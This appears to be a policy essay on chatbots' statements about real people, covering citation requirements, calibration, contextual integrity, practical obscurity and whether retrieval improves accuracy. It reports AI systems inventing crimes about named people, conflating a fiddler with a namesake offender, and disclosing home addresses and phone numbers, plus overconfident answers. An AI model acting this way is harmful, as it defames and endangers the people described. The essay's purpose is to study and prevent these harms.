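A citation that is wrong at least two times in three is too unreliable to support a correction request. Citing from memory may be more useful as a fallback. When Huang and colleagues deliberately gave a system poor search results, citations from memory did better than citations from the retrieved pages, and combining the two generally did best.

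The other approach doesn't change the model, but searches its training text after it answers. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that releases its training data. The tool finds the longest stretches of an answer that occur word for word in the training text, keeps the most distinctive ones, and shows up to ten documents for each. The training text contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), but an index sorted much like a dictionary lets the tool search it in about 4.5 seconds per answer.

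*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) examines a short biography of the singer Celine Dion. One matching stretch of text contains her date of birth, and another contains her birthplace in Quebec. A third, "performing at a young age and gained", would fit thousands of other musicians. Liu and colleagues had a language model rate the documents' relevance to the whole exchange on a scale from 0 to 3. The top document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50, so many of the documents were only loosely related to the answer.

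Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document is neither evidence for the answer nor proof that it caused the answer. OLMoTrace finds the document after the model has written its answer. The model may have learned Dion's birthday from many other pages that word it differently, and it might have written the same sentence if the matching page had never existed. To establish cause, researchers would have to retrain the model without the page and see whether the answer changed, which takes far too much computation to do for each claim. Mathematical methods can estimate the result without retraining, but Liu and colleagues consider the classical one unworkable for trillions of tokens.

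Researchers have blurred the distinction between support and reliance. *TRAK* (2023) defines fact tracing as finding the training examples that cause a model to produce a fact (reliance), but the benchmark it uses gives credit for finding texts that express the same fact (support).

Exact matching can also miss the true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. On longer passages, OLMoTrace ranked the true source far lower than a rival method did, because each changed name broke the match. Paraphrasing a biography would presumably break matches in the same way.

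A search of the training text could have helped Arve Hjalmar Holmen. If OpenAI had searched for his name and found no document linking him to a crime, it could have told him with reasonable confidence that the model had made the story up. If it had found one, he could have contacted the publisher. Outsiders can't run this search on most commercial models because the companies keep their training text private. But letting everyone search it would make personal information in the training data easier to find, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge about their own tool.

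### Confident and wrong

The main objection to answering from memory is that a model can be confident and wrong, especially about obscure people. The threshold rule works only if a model that is 99 percent sure is right about 99 percent of the time.

Kalai and colleagues' experiment gives reason to doubt this. In February 2026 they gave SimpleQA to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and each question explained the scoring. The models declined more often as the stakes rose, as they should. Yet at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. The experiment did not include a threshold of 0.99. All four were leading models at the time, though newer ones have since replaced them.

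Other researchers ask models to state their confidence as a number. *MSQA* (2026), a test with questions from many languages and cultures, found that most models were right only 20 to 50 percent of the time when they reported more than 90 percent confidence on culturally unfamiliar questions. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 34 percentage points for GPT-5.2, the best of the models it lists, and 68 for Qwen3-Next. These questions are probably the closest available stand-in for questions about a little-known person in a small town, although they aren't specifically about private individuals.

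More accurate models don't necessarily have better-calibrated confidence. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate of fifteen models, at 82.7 percent, but Claude Opus 4.6 was the best calibrated. Five of the fifteen did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and reports its true, low odds of being right. But Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well as the human tester, and the best-calibrated models were slightly too cautious on questions that nobody could know the answer to.

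Models also seem to judge their own accuracy worst when the question is about an obscure person, and obscure people most need protection from errors. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that overconfidence grew as questions got harder. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites work in which error rates rose as subjects became more obscure while confidence did not fall to match.

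Supporters can reply that operators have other signals besides a model's stated confidence. In *TailNLG* (2026), models assigned lower probabilities to text about obscure subjects, such as the Turkish cartoonist Doğan Güzel, than to text about London or Google, which suggests that these probabilities reflect unfamiliarity even when the models don't report it. An operator can also ask the same question twice and decline to answer if the responses disagree. Kalai and colleagues found that this check reduced errors in all four models they tested. It might well have caught the "multiple different stories" that ChatGPT gave about Holmen's brother. However, it can't catch a false story that a model gives every time, and the unfamiliarity signal won't help when a private individual shares a name with somebody famous.

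Further training can make a model's confidence a less reliable guide to its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and noticeably less so after reinforcement learning.

Even checking whether a model meets a threshold as high as 0.99 is hard. A tester would need about 300 claims in a row without an error to be 95 percent confident that the error rate was below 1 percent. Anybody can build such a test from reference books for the occupations of well-known people, but to test claims about private individuals' criminal convictions, the tester would first have to compile a file of their criminal records, including the people who have none. Until somebody can justify doing that, an operator can't reliably know whether a model meets the threshold for these claims, and the model should search or decline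 to answer.

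## The case for limiting disclosure even when a source exists

Requiring a source and requiring confidence both guard against false statements. Neither protects a woman who has moved to escape a violent former partner if a public register correctly lists her new address. If he asks a chatbot where she lives, a made-up address would be safer for her than the right one. A link to the register would add to the danger because he could use it to confirm the address.

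The third view is that a chatbot should leave out some facts about people, however good the source. Remedies for errors don't help when the facts are accurate, because there is nothing for the register to correct, and a model that declines only when its confidence is low would still answer. Wikipedia's editors follow a similar rule when they leave out home addresses that they could easily cite.

### Judging a flow of information

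Supporters of this view usually rely on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she argues that each social setting has norms about what information people may gather there and how they may pass it on, and that breaking those norms violates privacy even if the information was never secret. A patient who tells a doctor about an illness expects the doctor to tell a specialist, but not the patient's employer. In her later book *Privacy in Context*, excerpted by the American university network Internet2, she writes that people care most that information "flows appropriately", and she denies that privacy is a right to control personal information or to restrict access to it.

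Under the theory, whether a flow of information is acceptable depends on its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the terms on which the sender passes it on. A change in any of these can make an acceptable flow unacceptable, as can happen with a home address in a land register.

| | Register to a house buyer | Chatbot to a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The registry | A chatbot that has read the register or a copy |
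| Recipient | Somebody dealing with the property | Anybody who types the owner's name |
| Subject | The owner | The owner |
| Type of information | Name and home address | Name and home address |
| Terms | Owners must register so that others can check who owns a property | None, and the user need not give a reason |

The subject and the type of information are the same in both columns, so whether the address is "public" can't distinguish the two cases. A citation doesn't help either, since the recipient is still a stranger with no stated purpose. The direction of the search also matters, because a buyer usually starts with a house and wants the owner's name, while a stalker starts with a name and wants the house.

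Chatbots have already given out people's personal details. The security company Nisos, citing an investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, reports that ChatGPT used city property records to produce a professor's home address, the price of the home and the name of the professor's spouse. RBC-Ukraine describes another case, in which a graduate student at the University of Washington asked Google's chatbot Gemini about a colleague's research and received an answer that included the colleague's private phone number. She had once given the number when registering for a closed workshop, whose organisers needed it, but it was not needed to answer a question about her research.

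Contextual integrity is less helpful where people disagree about the norms. Doctors have had confidentiality rules for centuries, but nobody has settled what a chatbot may repeat from a register. Norms also differ between countries. Swedish websites have long listed the addresses and birthdays of most adults, so an answer that would alarm an American might seem ordinary to a Swede.

In a small survey for *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people how invasive it would be for a stranger to learn various things about them with a language model's help. Participants rated facts stated outright on a page as the least invasive, facts inferred from a page as more invasive, and conclusions drawn from several sources as the most invasive. But they disagreed about whether looking into public information violates privacy at all, with answers ranging from "not an invasion"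 to "severe invasion". People seem to agree that a compiled profile is worse than its parts, but not on whether it is wrong to read the parts.

### Public but hard to find

A compiled profile takes away the protection that scattered records offer, which American law calls "practical obscurity". The Supreme Court used the term in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), after a journalist and a press-freedom group had asked the FBI for a man's criminal record. The Court let the FBI withhold its summary even though courts and police stations around the country might hold the same information in files open to the public. It saw a "vast difference" between records that somebody could find by searching many local archives and a computerised summary in one place.

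Practical obscurity depends on the effort needed to find information. A determined investigator can overcome it, but an idle neighbour probably won't spend a week in county archives. SiliconANGLE (2025) points out that language models greatly reduce the effort of searching large amounts of data and drawing inferences about people.

The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a similar problem in *Google Spain* (2014). In 1998, on the Spanish labour ministry's orders, the newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed two notices about a property auction to recover social security debts from Mario Costeja González. More than ten years later, when the matter had long been resolved, a Google search for his name still brought up the notices. He asked Spain's data protection authority to act against both the newspaper and Google. The authority rejected his complaint against the newspaper, which had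 published the notices lawfully, but upheld the one against Google. Google appealed, and a Spanish court referred the case to the Court of Justice.

1. A search engine's operator processes personal data itself and is responsible for doing so, separately from the publishers of the pages.
2. A search for a name gives any user a structured overview of that person, which would have been very difficult to assemble before search engines. The search engine therefore affects privacy more than a single page does.
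3. The person can ask the operator to remove a link from the results for their name if the information is inadequate, irrelevant, no longer relevant or excessive. This applies even if the page is accurate and stays lawfully online.
4. The person's rights generally outweigh the operator's commercial interest and the public's interest in finding the page through the name. They may not if the person plays a role in public life.

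The remedy, called delisting, restores some obscurity without changing the historical record, because the newspaper's archive still contains the notices and other searches can still find them.

A rule that only requires a source could undo the protection that delisting gives. The auction notice is online, it supports the claim that Costeja González once owed money, and it is about the right man, so a chatbot that cited it would meet even the strictest version of the requirement. Delisting also applies only to searches for a name, but a chatbot may follow its first search with narrower ones, and a query about property auctions in 1998 could return the page even if the query didn't include his name. To give him the same protection, an operator would have to exclude the page from any answer about him, whichever query had found it, but could still use it to answer a question about auctions.

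Deleting the original post may not restore obscurity either. In incidents that Chen and colleagues reviewed, AI services often kept showing profiles of people, some of which included phone numbers, after the posts were gone.

### Does search expose people more than memory?

Researchers have mostly studied privacy in language models by trying to extract personal data from their weights. Chen and colleagues compared this risk with the risk from search. They randomly chose 30 first authors from a recent computer science conference, with their consent, and gave several models each person's name and main affiliation. They then checked by hand whether each claim in the models' profiles was true and about the right person. Four of the models worked both with and without search.

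| Model | Declined, no search | Facts correct, no search | Declined, with search | Facts correct, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10% | 0% | 0% | 71% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 97% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 70% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

Without search, four models produced no correct facts about anybody, and a fifth, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got about 7 percent of its facts right. Li and Shi's results would suggest higher accuracy, since about two in five of their models could state something specific about an ordinary working researcher. First authors on conference papers are often doctoral students, which may explain part of the difference. Li and Shi also tested different models with a different question.

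With search, GPT-4o offered about eight facts per person and got most of them right. When it could also reason before answering, its accuracy rose to 92 percent. Even with search, the other three models in the table got more than 90 percent of their facts wrong, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better when it had both search and reasoning. Search therefore exposed people only when the system was good at finding and reading the right pages. Developers are trying to improve that ability, so more systems may come to expose people in this way.

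Chen and colleagues take the fall in refusals as a sign that commercial models lack a safeguard against such requests. This may be right, but their refusal rate counts every run in which a model declined to answer. A model without search may decline because it has no information about the person, and would have no reason to decline once it had retrieved some pages.

They also built an agent, a system that carries out many steps by itself, to find out how much a stranger could learn. Human experts found about 15 facts per person in 18 minutes, all of them correct. The agent running on GPT-4o found about 70 in just over five minutes, and 92 percent of them were correct, though it declined 30 percent of the requests. It cost under $3 per person. At that price, practical obscurity offers these people very little protection.

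Whether a model refuses also depends on the product it runs in. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined every request when the researchers used it through Google's deep research feature, which writes long reports from many searches. The same model declined about one request in thirty when they ran it in their own agent.

An important limitation of the study is that it used academics as its subjects. Chen and colleagues chose them for their unusually detailed public records and describe the test as a worst case. Many of the facts were probably about publications and jobs, which researchers want people to find. Someone like Arve Hjalmar Holmen has far fewer pages to compile, but the information on them may be more sensitive.

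Reporters' tests using the names of ordinary people have been less systematic. In December 2025, Harrison Dupré reported in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* that the free web version of xAI's chatbot Grok gave out home addresses with very little prompting. The reporters entered the names of 33 people who were not public figures. According to Cluley (2025), in *Privacy concerns raised*, Grok returned ten current home addresses, seven former ones and four workplaces. Even if the names had been a random sample, the true rate for current addresses could plausibly be anywhere from about 17 to 47 percent. The lower figure would still be alarming for a free product.

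These counts don't show whether Grok found the addresses by searching or had them in its weights. In *Dear Chatbots*, Sherman (2026) connects the problem with data brokers, companies that compile and sell personal details. Their data can reach a chatbot by either route. A chatbot may find brokers' pages through search, and according to Nisos, 31 of the 578 brokers on California's register had shared or sold data to a developer of generative AI within the past year.

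Other incidents are equally hard to trace. The OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025) records that a user in Britain asked for a train company's contact details and received a private individual's number. In another case, Gemini allegedly gave out a man's personal number as a company's support line. RBC-Ukraine reports that the only known source was a comment he had posted on Quora 11 years earlier. A search could have found the comment, or the model could have learned the number in training.

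OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* says that before releasing the feature, the company tested for risks that browsing adds and strengthened protections for personal information published online. For people about whom little has been written, search very probably exposes more than memory does, because the model's weights contain so little about them. Memory matters more for facts that have since disappeared from the web, because no search would find them. A model's guesses based only on a name are a separate problem.

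### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have published guidance on how their models should treat personal information. OpenAI relies on a rule, while Anthropic mostly asks its model to use judgement.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells models to decline requests for someone's private or sensitive details, even if those details are already online. Neither users nor developers who build on the models can override this root rule. Whether information counts as private depends partly on context. For public figures, models should provide information that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm.

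In the document's examples, a model should give the office number when a user asks for the phone number of Toronto's mayor, and refusing would break the guidelines. If the user then asks for her personal mobile number, the model should decline. It should list estate agents in a Texan town with their contact details, because the agents advertise those details, but it shouldn't gather the home addresses of a company's employees. If a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a table of names and phone numbers, the model may produce one, since the user already has the information.

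This is quite close to contextual integrity, because the type of information and the person's role matter more than whether a page exists. OpenAI also wants citations for personal data where possible, so an answer with a source must still meet the privacy rule. The company updated the document on 18 August 2026, and the changes it lists in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) don't mention privacy.

In *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic includes "individual privacy and freedom from undue surveillance" in a list of values that Claude should weigh against each other. The list also includes the right to access information. It is in no particular order and doesn't distinguish public figures from private individuals, so a person's public standing would matter only through its effect on the harms and benefits of an answer.

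Under the constitution, one factor in weighing a harm is how much difference Claude's answer makes, which is less when the information is freely available. Sharing an address from a public website would therefore count as a smaller harm than sharing one that nobody else could find. OpenAI's rule explicitly makes no such allowance. But Anthropic doesn't treat availability as decisive. In an example about dangerous gases, Askell and colleagues write that Claude shouldn't hand over detailed instructions without hesitation just because the user could find them elsewhere.

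Anthropic sets firmer limits for its customers. Its usage policy, as reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, prohibits collecting private information such as "non-public contact details" without permission. An address in an open register arguably falls outside that phrase. Another clause prohibits violating privacy rights under the applicable law, so whether a customer may collect such an address could depend on where the customer is.

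A rule makes failures easier to identify, as Askell and colleagues acknowledge, although they generally prefer to rely on Claude's judgement because rules can't anticipate every case. In 2026 ChatGPT gave the journalist Matt Novak his own old phone number and a former address (Gizmodo, *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, 2026). Since ChatGPT couldn't know that it was talking to Novak, the answer looks like a breach of OpenAI's rule. If Claude had given the same answer, a critic would have to argue that it had weighed the considerations badly before calling it a failure.

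Neither document guarantees how a model behaves. OpenAI says that its production models don't yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*, and Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe tests that measure how well the models follow it.

### "They could find it anyway"

Critics of limits on disclosure reply that a chatbot reveals only what a user could find without it. Gizmodo points out that residents of every American city used to receive a book of names, addresses and phone numbers, and considered this normal. If a user can find the same details on a data broker's page with one search, a chatbot's refusal may inconvenience honest users while barely delaying a stalker.

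But the phone book was more limited than a chatbot. It covered one area, people could pay to stay out of it, and it didn't add a spouse's name or the price of the house. The reply is weaker for profiles than for single facts, as the difference between 15 facts and 70 in the study by Chen and colleagues suggests. It also doesn't apply to the researcher whose phone number Gemini included in an answer, because the student hadn't been looking for it.

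An exercise that Askell and colleagues recommend to Claude exposes another weakness. They suggest imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message and choosing the best single policy for all of them. Suppose m of the 1,000 want to harm the person they ask about. If each of the others gains a benefit b from the answer, and each malicious user causes harm h, answering does more good than harm only when

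(1,000 − m) × b > m × h

Suppose, for illustration, that five of every 1,000 users who request a piece of information about someone are malicious. Disclosing it does more good than harm only if the harm from each malicious user is less than 199 times the benefit to each harmless one. Disclosing a home address probably fails this test, since most harmless users could reach the person some other way and stalking can ruin a life. Disclosing that a surgeon's licence has been suspended probably passes.

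If half of the malicious users and half of the harmless ones would have found the fact without the chatbot, the extra harm and the extra benefit of disclosure both fall by half, so the comparison between them stays the same. The fact's availability elsewhere favours disclosure only if malicious users are more persistent than harmless ones. Some are, but others act on impulse, and even a small obstacle may stop them.

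### Shielding the powerful

A more serious objection is that broad refusals protect people who deserve scrutiny. The FBI record in the *Reporters Committee* case belonged to a man whose family company had allegedly obtained defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The journalists had a good reason to ask for it, but the principle of practical obscurity helped keep it from them. A chatbot that declined every question about a named person's past would obstruct the same kind of reporting on a much larger scale.

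Limiting disclosure would also obstruct due diligence, the checks people make before trusting somebody with money, work or their safety. A tenant may want to know whether a landlord has kept other people's deposits, and a charity may want to check a new treasurer. Most landlords and treasurers are not public figures, yet they have power over the person asking. If chatbots refuse to answer, large companies and newspapers can still pay for databases and investigators, but a tenant usually can't.

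*Google Spain* makes an exception for people with a role in public life, and OpenAI's rule gives public figures less protection. Both exceptions are too narrow to cover the landlord. Contextual integrity suggests a better approach, which is to disclose a fact only if it is relevant to the person's role. The landlord's court judgments over deposits are relevant to a tenant, but the landlord's divorce and medical history are not.

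A chatbot can't check who is asking. A stalker can claim to be a journalist, and a real journalist may not want to tell an AI company about a story. It is therefore safer to base a rule on the type of fact than on the user's stated purpose. An operator could let its system disclose professional sanctions but withhold home addresses from everyone, accepting that an investigator will occasionally need an address and have to find it elsewhere. The operator would also need to record refusals to learn which legitimate enquiries it was blocking.

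### How to measure the exposure

A better experiment than any so far would recruit several hundred people from the general population, including some with common names and some with almost no online presence. They would privately list facts about themselves that they would mind a stranger knowing, and later confirm which ones a system had found. Nobody would have to compile a file on people who hadn't agreed to it, which is a problem when testing claims about criminal convictions.

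The same model would then answer the same questions about them from memory and with search. Volunteers would look for the same facts with an ordinary search engine, in no more time than the model took. Comparing the model's answers from memory with its answers from search would measure how much exposure retrieval adds. The volunteers' results would test the claim that people could find the facts anyway. If they found nearly as much as the model, that claim would be largely correct, and data brokers would be a better target for regulation than chatbots.

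Repeating the search condition with the developer's privacy rules switched off would also measure how much information those rules withhold and how many harmless answers they block. Thirty participants would be too few to distinguish a system that reveals 20 percent of home addresses from one that reveals 30 percent. That would take about 300 people per condition if each condition used different people, and fewer if every condition used the same people.

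## Does retrieval make statements about people more accurate?

A source requirement is easier to defend if chatbots make fewer false statements about people when they search than when they answer from memory. Capable models do make fewer when the person is well documented. For most other people, the evidence is thin, and some of it suggests that searching leads to more false statements.

### How often memory fails

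The best-known test of what models remember about people is PersonQA, a set of questions about publicly available facts. OpenAI built it for its own use and has not published the questions, so outsiders can't repeat it. According to OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub*, the models answer without browsing, though the company expects that browsing would help.

In April 2025 OpenAI published results showing that two new reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, made things up more often than the older o1. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI report claims its latest models hallucinate more* gave o4-mini's hallucination rate as 48 percent, three times that of o1. OpenAI's system card for the two models also listed how often each was right, and the last column here is the remainder.

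| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

Per hundred questions, o3 got 12 more right than o1 and 17 more wrong, because it attempted nearly all of them. Headlines about hallucination left out the increase in correct answers. OpenAI attributed both increases to o3 making more claims overall. The smaller o4-mini also answered more questions than o1 but got fewer right.

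These models are now outdated, and their exact scores were never very stable. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, from two months earlier, listed o1 as right 55 percent of the time and wrong 20 percent of the time. eWeek reported PersonQA accuracy from 17 to 70 percent and hallucination rates from 13 to 52 percent across the models on OpenAI's hub.

The hallucination sections of OpenAI's recent system cards no longer report PersonQA, so they don't show how current models do on the same test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead use conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. OpenAI measures whether the new model makes any error in them and whether it repeats the flagged one. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. The repeat measure is a good idea, since somebody like Arve Hjalmar Holmen would want to know whether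 the next model will tell the same story about him. But only users can flag a conversation, and Holmen would never see most of the conversations about him.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update, adds a set of "high stakes" prompts on medicine, law and finance, where a wrong answer could harm the user. GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rate was roughly 60 percent lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on this set and on the card's two others. None of the three sets is about people, so the card has no separate category for false claims that damage other people's reputations.

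Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has the same gap. Its section on factual hallucinations relies on AA-Omniscience, a general knowledge test that is currently the most informative public measure of what models can recall.

### What "hallucination rate" means

In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as business, health and law. A model's net score is the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, so declining to answer doesn't lower it. The current version leaves out questions that had become too easy.

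Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79 percent of its answers right and a net score of 67. These figures imply that it gets about 12 percent wrong and declines or only partly answers about 9 percent. This is much better recall than in the 2025 results on PersonQA, but the questions are different, and few in AA-Omniscience are likely to be about little-known people.

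However, Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 percent, and a small model called LFM3-1.7B is close behind the leaders at 8 percent. Artificial Analysis calculates this rate by dividing wrong answers by all answers that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals, so Fable 5.2's rate is about 12 out of 21, or 57 percent. LFM3-1.7B is too small to store many facts, so it probably scores well by declining most questions. *Behold Mythos!* reported a similar pattern for the earlier Claude Fable 5, which ranked first for accuracy and fifteenth for avoiding hallucination.

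OpenAI appears to calculate its rates as shares of all questions. In the table of short factual questions in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the shares of right and wrong answers add up to no more than 100 percent for each of the seven models, as expected if both are shares of the whole test. Calculating the PersonQA rate in three ways shows that the choice of denominator matters a lot.

| Model | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of questions attempted | Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly |
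|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 16% | 25% | 30% |
| o3 | 33% | 36% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 48% | 57% | 75% |

By the last measure, o3 is worse than o4-mini, although o3 gave far fewer wrong answers. The middle column is the relevant one for a reader deciding whether to believe an answer. The last column is probably the most relevant for questions about private individuals. A model has almost no information about them and can correctly answer almost none of these questions, so it matters more whether the model declines to answer or invents something.

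Even that column is only a rough guide, because an unfamiliar name may make a model decline more readily than an obscure question about law does. Models also differ in how often they decline for reasons unrelated to how much they know. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 declines less often than Mythos 5, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is about the same. When OpenAI (2025) ran its hallucination tests on two Claude 4 models without browsing, the models refused up to 70 percent of the questions. OpenAI considered this a limit on their usefulness, but a refusal is often the best available result for the person the question is about.

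### The same model with and without search

Isolating the effect of retrieval requires asking one model the same questions with search on and with search off. Many published comparisons don't do this. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* reports that GPT-5's responses were about 45 percent less likely to contain a factual error than GPT-4o's, but both models had web search, so the figure measures the effect of changing models. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* concludes that search tools help, but Google's benchmark tests memory and search with separate sets of questions.

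The closest thing to a proper comparison on people comes from OpenAI's work on GPT-5. OpenAI asked several models for biographies of notable individuals, using prompts from a 2023 test called FActScore, with browsing on and with browsing off. OpenAI then used o3, which was also one of the models under test, to split each biography into separate claims and check them online in batches of ten. OpenAI's launch posts gave approximately these shares of false claims:

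| Model | Browsing off | Browsing on |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 24% | 6% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 3% | 1% |

Search removed about three quarters of o3's false claims and about two thirds of GPT-5's. Changing the model did even more, since GPT-5 without search made fewer errors than o3 with it. A gain from 3 percent to 1 percent may sound too small to matter, but a biography contains many claims. If each of n claims is false with probability e, and the errors are independent, the chance that a biography has at least one is

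1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If errors are independent, a biography of 30 claims has about a 60 percent chance of containing at least one false claim when the error rate is 3 percent per claim, and about a 26 percent chance when it is 1 percent. Real errors tend to cluster, which would lower both figures. Still, search would prevent false statements about many people.

There are reasons to treat the result cautiously. The people in the test are notable, so a search can find pages about them. The score counts false claims but not omissions, so a short, bland biography does well. The grader checks claims on the same web that the model searches, so if a falsehood appears on several sites, the model may repeat it and the grader may mark it as true. Automated grading is also imprecise. In a related check on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, human reviewers agreed with OpenAI's grader on only 75 percent of claims,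 although OpenAI thought the grader was usually right when they disagreed.

Retrieval has a larger effect on short questions. In a table OpenAI published in August 2025, GPT-4o answered 44 percent of SimpleQA questions correctly without the web. OpenAI had reported 90 percent that March for a version of GPT-4o trained to search. The test favours search because its writers had to support each answer with web pages.

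The most direct 2026 evidence about people comes from Chen and colleagues' exposure study of 30 conference authors. Search made GPT-4o's answers mostly right, but Qwen3 Coder and Doubao 1.5 Pro went from declining most requests to answering all of them, nearly always wrongly. Those wrong answers were clearly worse for the researchers they described than the earlier refusals.

Newer models have overtaken the ones in the study and would probably read the retrieved pages better. But the older models' results make it hard to claim that search by itself improves accuracy. Search gives a model material to write from, but a model that reads poorly will report it inaccurately. Nobody seems to have published a larger comparison that covers ordinary people.

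### Who should gain most

Retrieval should help most where the model's memory is worst, and several studies from 2023 found that to be on facts that rarely appear in the training text. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. For BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 25 percent with about ten such documents to more than 55 percent with about ten thousand. When they removed the relevant documents for some questions and retrained a smaller model from scratch, its accuracy on those questions fell, which is good evidence that the documents had produced the knowledge.

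*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2023) compared language models' accuracy with and without retrieval. The paper introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions on subjects ranging from famous to obscure, with popularity measured by Wikipedia page views. Many of the questions concern facts about people, such as their occupation, birthplace or father. One of the models, a version of GPT-3, answered every question twice, once from memory and once with a retrieved passage.

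| | Right with retrieval | Wrong with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Right from memory | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong from memory | 17% | 49% |

Retrieval corrected 17 percent of the answers and introduced errors in 10 percent, a net gain of 7 points. The new errors mostly came from bad passages. The top passage contained the answer in only 14 percent of these cases, compared with 88 percent of the cases where retrieval corrected a mistake. The gains were concentrated among less popular subjects. For popular subjects, a passage was more likely to replace a correct answer from memory with a wrong one. Mallen and colleagues therefore had the system retrieve only when a subject's popularity fell below a threshold, which worked better than always retrieving. This supports the view that a model may answer from memory when its confidence is high, at least for people as famous as Einstein.

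A simple model shows how far the argument extends. Suppose the search finds a good page about the right person with probability r, and the model then answers correctly with probability u. If the search finds nothing useful, the model still answers correctly with probability d. Accuracy with search is

r × u + (1 − r) × d

which has to beat m, the accuracy from memory alone. The values below are only illustrative. They assume that u is 95 percent and that useless pages cost the model a fifth of its usual accuracy, so that d = 0.8m.

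| Person | Memory alone (m) | Chance of a good page (r) | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| World-famous scientist | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Regional politician | 10% | 80% | 78% |
| Private individual | 1% | 5% | 6% |

Retrieval improves accuracy most for people whom the web documents fairly well but whom the model hardly remembers. This group includes most local officials, ordinary academics, company directors and minor athletes. For less prominent people, r falls along with m. There may be no good page about a private individual, and then search can hardly make answers more accurate. It can only give the model a reason to decline, but Qwen3 Coder answered instead.

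Older results on biographies are similar. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), who created FActScore, had people check the claims in biographies one by one against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 58 percent of ChatGPT's claims and 71 percent of those from Perplexity, a chatbot that searches. These were different systems, so search may not explain the whole gap. Both were less accurate about more obscure people. On short questions, by contrast, retrieval had largely removed this drop in accuracy. One possible reason is that a biography needs dozens of facts, and when the available page has only five, the model tends to supply the rest itself.

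### The fiddler and the other MacIsaac

Retrieval also produces errors that a model working from memory would be unlikely to make. The Canadian Press reported one in December 2025. Ashley MacIsaac, a Juno-winning fiddler, was due to play a concert for the Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia. The organisers cancelled it after seeing a Google AI Overview, the AI-written summary above Google's search results, that wrongly described him as a sex offender.

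The description was false. MacIsaac later learned that Google's software had combined details of his career with online articles about the crimes of another man in Atlantic Canada who had the same last name. The First Nation apologised to MacIsaac and said it regretted the harm to his reputation and livelihood. Google replied that its AI Overviews change frequently and that when they misinterpret web content, it uses those cases to improve its systems. MacIsaac told The Canadian Press that he worried about what might have happened if the summary had come up while he was crossing a border.

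ChatGPT's story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen had no known source, whereas the answer about MacIsaac had sources that may have been entirely accurate about the man they described. A rule requiring a link would not have stopped that answer, but one requiring a page about the right person would have, and comparing first names might have been enough to apply it. The organisers could have discovered the mistake by opening the articles, but people who read a summary often don't open its sources.

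Journalists had also written about MacIsaac for three decades, so there was plenty of correct material to retrieve. Evidently, even a famous person can be confused with a namesake when the question or the software brings up a page about a crime.

The risk grows with the number of people who share a name. Suppose that N other people share it, and that a fraction c of people have a conviction that a news site has reported. The chance that a search will turn up a conviction for at least one of them is

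1 − (1 − c)ᴺ

With c at 1 in 500 and 200 namesakes, a user who asks whether a blameless man has a criminal record would have about a 33 percent chance of finding a real article that appears to confirm it. These numbers are invented. N is far larger when only the last name has to match, as in MacIsaac's case, and close to zero for Holmen, whose full name is rare. Searching is therefore safer for Holmen than for a John Smith, however little either has published.

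### Pages that mislead

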